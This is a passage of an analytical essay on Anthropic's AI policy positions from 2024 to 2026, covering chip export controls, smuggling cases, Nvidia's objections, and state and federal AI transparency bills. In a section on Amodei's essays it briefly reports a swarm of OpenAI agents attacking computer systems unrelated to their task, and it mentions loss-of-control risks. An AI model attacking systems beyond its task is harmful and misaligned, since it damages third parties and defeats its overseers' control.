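Both incidents happened, but they are weak evidence for chip controls. In the first, a woman entering mainland China from Macau hid 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones under a false belly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly*. The processors were ordinary desktop computer parts, and the motive was to avoid import tax, according to TechEBlog's *China Customs Woman Smuggle Intel CPUs Fake Pregnancy*. PC Gamer's *Nvidia denies 'tall tales' that chips are being smuggled* said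 the stories were real but that neither involved Nvidia products. That seems wrong about the lobster incident, since the article Anthropic cited has "Nvidia GPUs" in its headline.

A third example was more misleading because it sounded more serious. Anthropic described a "major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, to China through South Korea. The chips converted analogue signals to digital ones, according to Mezha.Media, and were not AI chips. They were worth about $225 each, roughly a hundredth of the price of an H100. They needed an export permit because the South Korean government had classed them as strategic goods, The Korea Times (2024) reported.

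The best example was a Singapore case in which, by Anthropic's account, prosecutors alleged a $390 million scheme to send servers with Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) described this as his first public acknowledgement of smuggling after long denials. Huang also said that he had learned in 2024 of a government investigation into whether Megaspeed, a customer, was diverting chips to China. Nvidia made its "tall tales" statement after he learned of the investigation. He maintained that Nvidia had obeyed the law and had found no proof against Megaspeed, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising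 Senate hearing* (2026).

Nvidia also accused Anthropic of trying to "manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI". Anthropic does stand to gain from export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. It also wrote that there were too few chips to build large data centres in America and abroad at the same time, so limits on foreign buyers could leave more for American labs. Nvidia's interest was at least as strong, since it had shipped about a million H20s, worth $12 billion, to China in 2024. Anthropic also had a reason to avoid the quarrel because, as PC Gamer pointed out, it depends on Nvidia's hardware.

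### Do controls strengthen Huawei?

Huang's more substantial objection, made to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in 2025, was that demand in a market continues when America is absent and that Huawei was already stepping in. Anthropic replied that selling chips to China would not stop the Chinese Communist Party from pursuing self-reliance. This is probably true of the Party, but Chinese companies have their own preferences. A cloud provider that cannot buy from Nvidia has to buy from Huawei, and its money and technical feedback help Huawei improve.

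Anthropic's better reply depends on timing. It expected the first country to build powerful AI, perhaps by 2027, to gain a decisive advantage. If that is right, a lead now may be worth facing a stronger Huawei in the 2030s. But if the effects of AI take decades to play out, the same controls could leave China with a chip industry that Washington can no longer constrain. Doubts about Anthropic's timeline are therefore also reasons to be less confident in its export policy.

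In the dispute over the H20, Anthropic conceded that Huawei made chips with more raw computing power. But a chip generating text must constantly fetch data from its memory, so memory speed often limits how fast a model can run, and no Chinese chip had memory as fast as the H20's. Clark cited an estimate by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, that the H20 ran models about twice as fast as Huawei's 910C and 20% faster than the H100. On that estimate, Washington was allowing China to buy a chip that was better for running models than the H100, which it had banned from sale there.

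### What happened to the chip rules

The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025, about a month after Anthropic's submission. By then, Chinese companies had ordered another 1.3 million of the chips, worth $16 billion. The Commerce Department announced on 13 May that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to comply with it. Anthropic's proposals for agreements with Tier 2 countries and a lower licence-free limit were meant to amend that rule, so they no longer applied.

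In July the administration reversed its decision on the H20. Clark told Congress in September that large-scale exports would "surrender America's most critical advantage" in AI. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, if the government received 25% of the revenue. A year later, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Washington still allowed such sales case by case, but Nvidia had stopped selling the chip there. The company still earned $2.4 billion in one quarter from less advanced chips sold in China.

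Anthropic had asked for export controls on "certain model weights", the files that make up a trained model. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's own latest models. A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about its Fable 5 model, as Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

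The reversals on chips strengthened the case for legislation, since an administration cannot simply drop a limit that Congress has written into law. By September 2026, six months after Clark left the policy job, Anthropic was supporting three bills:

- The AI OVERWATCH Act would bar sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips in foreign data centres and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.
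- The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines, and give allies 150 days to align their own controls.

Anthropic left the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, after the council asked Congress to remove the bills from the annual defence bill. According to Curi (2026), in *Anthropic breaks from major tech group over chips*, the council argued that the bills would hurt American dominance in world markets and called 18 months "an eternity". Anthropic lost some influence within the industry by leaving, which makes it harder to dismiss its position as just talk.

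In 2025 Nvidia successfully lobbied, with White House support, to remove a similar measure from that year's defence bill. Faisal reported that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Senate Banking Committee chair and the last lawmaker whose approval the bills needed, agreed to attach them to the new defence bill. Congress had not yet passed that bill.

### Did the American lead grow?

In April 2025 Anthropic wrote that the gap in compute was "poised to grow", but the gap in capability does not seem to have grown. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. That average is close to the six months Clark reported for R1 and casts some doubt on his figure of 18 months for the earlier lead, though Epoch used a different measure. In July 2026 Anthropic said that Chinese rivals were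 rapidly closing the gap, according to *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026).

These results do not show that chip controls failed. The policy Anthropic recommended has not been tested, because the Diffusion Rule never took effect, sales of the H20 resumed and smugglers got other chips through. Without any controls, Chinese labs might have caught up completely. But they kept pace better than their training compute would predict, which counts against the first step of Anthropic's argument, at least in its simple form. In 2026 Anthropic attributed this to unauthorised distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a better one without permission. If that is correct, tighter chip controls would not stop one of the main ways Chinese developers are catching up.

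## Which transparency rules did Anthropic propose, and which laws did it back or resist?

Anthropic wanted the largest AI developers to publish their safety frameworks and test results, and to face penalties for lying about them. Developers would still decide what their frameworks contained. In 2025 Anthropic opposed a ban on state AI laws and endorsed California's SB 53, while Clark criticised New York's RAISE Act. In June 2026 Amodei concluded that transparency laws were not enough and asked for the government to have the power to block dangerous models, but the draft bill Anthropic showed to Congress would have made that power hard to use.

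### The proposals of 2024 and 2025

In October 2024, a month after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Anthropic published *The case for targeted regulation*, which described the kind of law it would prefer. It urged governments to act within 18 months, largely because models' test scores were rising quickly. In a year, the best result on SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems, had risen from 1.96% to 49%. On the hardest section of GPQA, a science test, models' scores had risen from 38.8% to 77.3%, close to the human experts' 81.2%. Anthropic acknowledged that a frontier model still gave someone planning a chemical or biological attack only a little more help than existing software and the internet, but it thought this advantage was growing rapidly.

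Anthropic wanted a simple law that did two main things. It would require companies to publish a safety framework and a set of risk evaluations for each new generation of models, with some way for outsiders to verify them. It would also reward good frameworks, because under disclosure alone "companies could simply declare very weak safety and security practices". A regulator might name the threats that every framework must address, set standards for frameworks, or compare them and hold the worst companies to account. Anthropic was unsure which of these would work best. It did not propose a threshold for which companies the law would cover.

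It was more specific nine months later, in *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025). A covered developer would have to:

- write a "Secure Development Framework", a new name for a safety framework, explaining how it assesses and reduces unreasonable risks
- publish the framework, minus sensitive details, and certify that it is following it
- publish a system card, which summarises a model's tests, their results and the safeguards, whenever it releases a model
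- tell the truth about its compliance

Anthropic suggested that the rules cover companies with annual revenue of around $100 million or annual research or capital spending of around $1 billion. It invited start-ups to comment on these figures and wanted officials to review them periodically.

Anthropic proposed making it illegal to lie about compliance, but did not say how large the penalty should be. The ban was also meant to protect whistleblowers, because existing law already protects many employees who report lawbreaking and would then cover those who expose false statements. As with Anthropic's amendments to SB 1047, the ban would add no protection for an employee who thinks a framework is dangerous when the company has described it honestly.

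The proposal left almost all of the substance to the developer, which would choose its own tests, its safeguards and the results that would stop a release. No outsider would have to audit any of it. The framework had to address chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and models acting autonomously against their developers' wishes. The list omitted cyberattacks, although Anthropic had stressed them in 2024 and Amodei would cite them in 2026 as the main reason for stricter rules.

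The July proposal also dropped the second half of the October one, which asked the law to reward better frameworks, and it did not explain how to deal with a company that declares very weak practices. Anthropic argued that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. It also pointed out that companies could withdraw their voluntary disclosures at any time, and that a law would stop them. This is a benefit, but a smaller one than Anthropic had wanted in October.

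### The ban on state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years. Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times op-ed on 5 June, *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook*. He argued that it was too blunt, because nobody could predict what AI would look like in ten years, and that it would stop states from acting without creating a national policy. He proposed instead a federal transparency standard, which could then override state laws. The Senate removed the ban on 1 July by 99 votes to 1, a margin that makes it hard to credit any one opponent.

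Amodei objected only to preemption without a federal standard. In October 2024 Anthropic had already called federal legislation ideal, because it would be uniform and could draw on the government's expertise in bioterrorism and cybersecurity. Anthropic described state laws as a "backstop" in case Congress was too slow, and said a federal law could later preempt them. It repeated its preference for a federal framework in December 2025, when it explained how it would comply with SB 53.

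Samin, the campaigner who criticised Anthropic's conduct on SB 1047, has reported, citing unnamed sources, that Clark pressed a congressman for federal preemption in December 2024. Nobody has confirmed the account. It would contradict the company's public position only if Clark asked for preemption without a serious federal standard, and it is unclear from Samin's report whether he did.

### California's SB 53

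After his veto, Newsom convened a working group of AI experts, which recommended an approach it called "trust, but verify". Anthropic welcomed the group's draft report and its call for more transparency about how developers make their systems safe. On 9 July 2025, two days after Anthropic published its own proposal, Senator Scott Wiener announced that he was expanding SB 53 into a transparency law for the largest companies. He credited the working group in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. The two plans overlap heavily, but both followed the group's draft, so the overlap is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence.

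Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, five days before the Legislature passed it. This was a much clearer commitment than its letter to Newsom about SB 1047. Anthropic argued that without a law, competition would give companies more and more reason to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The bill went further than the July proposal. It requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, disclose summaries of the risks from models they use only internally, and protect employees who report a specific and substantial danger, even if nobody has lied.

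In its endorsement, Anthropic worried that the bill's threshold of 10^26 training operations might miss some powerful models. It also wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. Winshell (2025) reported in the San Francisco Public Press that the bill had lost safety and liability provisions after lobbying by the technology industry (*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Three months later, he found that late amendments had narrowed the group of employees the law protects (*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, 2025). The final text mainly covers staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer on another team who notices the same danger has to rely on older law.

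### Clark, Bores and New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Clark criticised it on X within days, though he said Anthropic had not taken an official position. He thought some of its definitions were too broad or unclear, and that fines of several million dollars for minor, technical violations were a real risk to "smaller companies". Alex Bores, the state assemblyman who wrote the bill, replied that this was misleading because the bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power to train frontier models.

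Bores was right about which companies the bill covered. A developer that spends $100 million on computing may be smaller than Google, but most people reading Clark's post would have thought of start-ups, which the bill exempted. Clark's point about the size of the fines was stronger. The maximum for a first violation was then $10 million, or a tenth of the computing budget of a company just above the $100 million threshold.

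RAISE also differed from the laws Anthropic preferred because the version passed in June prohibited developers from releasing a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Anthropic had opposed letting the state make that sort of judgement in California, which may explain its coolness towards RAISE better than any danger to small firms. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after negotiating changes that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. Anthropic then welcomed it. In 2026 Amodei counted RAISE among the laws that Anthropic had helped to pass, without mentioning Clark's criticism. His claim can only be fair if it refers to the final version.

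The table compares Anthropic's July 2025 proposal with the two laws as enacted. The figures for New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| | Anthropic's proposal | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to publish a framework | Developers with about $100 million in revenue, or $1 billion in research or capital spending | Developers with over $500 million in revenue | Developers with over $500 million in revenue |
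| Deadline for reporting incidents | None | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Compulsory outside audits | No | No | No |
| Maximum fine for a first violation | Not stated | $1 million | $1 million |
| In force | – | January 2026 | January 2027 |

Anthropic had sought California's 15-day deadline for SB 1047. But a developer covered by both laws has to meet the shorter deadline, so from 2027 Anthropic will usually have 72 hours. Both states also set a higher revenue threshold than Anthropic had suggested and dropped its alternative test based on spending. So a laboratory with billions from investors and almost no customers does not need a framework under either law, although it would have needed one under Anthropic's proposal.

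Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which Amodei says Anthropic also helped to pass. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

### Regulatory capture, or disclosure that prevents nothing?

In October 2025 Clark published *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay on why AI progress frightened him. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded that Anthropic was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He said the company was mainly responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups.

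It is easy to accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture, which means a company bending regulation to its own advantage. Anthropic already publishes what SB 53 requires, and said in its endorsement that the bill would formalise practices it already followed. The law therefore costs it little, while a newer competitor has to hire people to write frameworks and reports, perhaps different ones for each state. Frightening forecasts create demand for such laws and advertise how powerful the company's products are.

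Clark replied that working with start-ups had helped shape Anthropic's views, and that simple rules with a threshold to protect smaller companies would help the whole industry. He compared transparency to labels on food and medicine, said the federal government was best placed to handle it, and offered to work with Sacks. He also repeated the case he had made to Congress in June for early, moderate rules.

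The thresholds are a good answer to the claim about start-ups, since companies below $500 million in revenue do not have to publish a framework. The law's main burden falls on large rivals, several of which had published their own frameworks, so Anthropic gained little over them. It is also hard to hold Anthropic mainly responsible for the state bills, since Wiener had written SB 1047 before Anthropic proposed any changes and Clark had publicly criticised RAISE. But Sacks was right that Anthropic has a commercial interest in which rules pass. Its choice of threshold and its preference for flexible frameworks both suit its size and existing practices.

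Safety advocates made the opposite complaint, that disclosure alone prevents nothing. Under SB 53, as under Anthropic's version of SB 1047, a developer can lawfully release a dangerous model as long as it follows its own framework, however weak. If the developer lies, the maximum fine is $1 million, which is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company large enough to need a framework. Competitors may weaken their own frameworks if they see a weak one go unpunished.

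Anthropic had conceded the core of this argument in October 2024. Its best defence is that disclosure was a first step. Lawmakers would learn from published results which risks were real and could then write narrow rules against them. This depends on lawmakers acting on the evidence before a disaster happens. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in January 2026 Amodei still thought transparency legislation was the right place to start.

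### The change of position in June 2026

Five months later, Amodei thought it was time for more. He wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that transparency laws, chip controls and data on AI's effects on jobs "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible". Anthropic had told Newsom in August 2024 that prescriptive rules might make sense in two to three years, so the change came close to that timeline.

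He said the earlier caution came from the difficulty of writing rules for risks that had not yet taken shape. Anthropic had seen this problem with its own Responsible Scaling Policy, where requirements that turned out to matter little could take up 95% of the effort while the company discovered serious risks that were not on its list. He thought the risks had since become concrete, and his main example was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities had alarmed governments and banks. He did not cite anything revealed through SB 53, but the law had been in force for less than six months.

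Anthropic's new Advanced AI Framework proposed mandatory testing by qualified third parties for models above a computing threshold. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model or reverse its release if the risks were unacceptable. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, Anthropic also proposed tying fines to a company's global revenue, which would answer the complaint about trivial penalties.

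Anthropic kept its earlier position on preemption. Sunil (2026), in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations*, reported that the company asked Congress not to block state laws unless lawmakers passed a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

Clark had handed over the policy job in March, but he too argued for strong regulation in October. By then he thought AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027.

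### The leaked bill

On 16 October, Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. A company spokesperson said the draft represented Anthropic's June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), but it was noticeably weaker than them. It would have let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Anthropic had offered California a similar exception for imminent catastrophes in July 2024, when it was arguing against most enforcement before harm occurred.

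Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, identified further problems. Outside evaluators would not need a licence or have to meet any standards, so they could compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not defer to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but the bill did not mention the harm of leaving the model on the market. The bill would also override SB 53, RAISE and SB 315, and stop state courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin, who had summarised the SB 1047 amendments two years earlier, said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

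Anthropic had reasons to want a judge involved. The Commerce Department would have held the blocking power, and in June it had imposed export controls on Anthropic's models. Amodei had asked from the start for protection against political favouritism. Hashim acknowledged this motive and conceded that the draft was better than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act, on company security and automated AI research.

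A court hearing is a reasonable safeguard against an arbitrary official, but the bill could provide one without a one-sided list of harms. The bill's rigidity is even harder to defend. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, and the states could no longer fill the gap. A year earlier, Anthropic had complained that SB 53 did not let regulators update the rules.

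Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, answered that the draft did not include everything the company wanted and that some of Amodei's newer ideas were not ready to become law. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a draft bill need not be a company's ideal, but thought these terms were bad even as a compromise. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Cimino had conceded the preemption language was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic had promised to revise it.

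### Amodei's November proposals

The newer ideas came from Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September essay that called for slower progress in AI capabilities. His reasons were that AI was increasingly building its own successors and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same access as employees, and committed Anthropic to doing so. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that competition was making AI more dangerous, but questioned whether the industry should police itself, particularly under the guidance of a company that was winning the race and preparing to sell shares.

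On 30 November, Amodei (2026) turned these ideas into five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing the frontier as a whole. Deutscher (2026), in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*, reported that a company would have to assess the risks whenever it began developing a model or wanted to use one internally, well before any public release. A federal agency or licensed auditors would check its work and stage mock cyberattacks to see whether thieves could steal the model. The government would also block the development of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

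That is stricter than anything Anthropic had proposed before, including Amodei's 2023 testimony. It also reverses the October draft on two points. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that auditors would need a licence and that a federal law would be "a floor rather than a ceiling", leaving states free to go further in most areas.

Amodei also announced voluntary steps. Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, and it would wait 14 days after training any model that advanced the frontier before using it to improve later ones. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A competitor that doesn't make the same promise can use the time to catch up, which is a good argument for putting the waiting period into law.

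*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that the proposals met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. Their prospects may improve when Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Stanton (2026) expected the White House might still resist (*Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).
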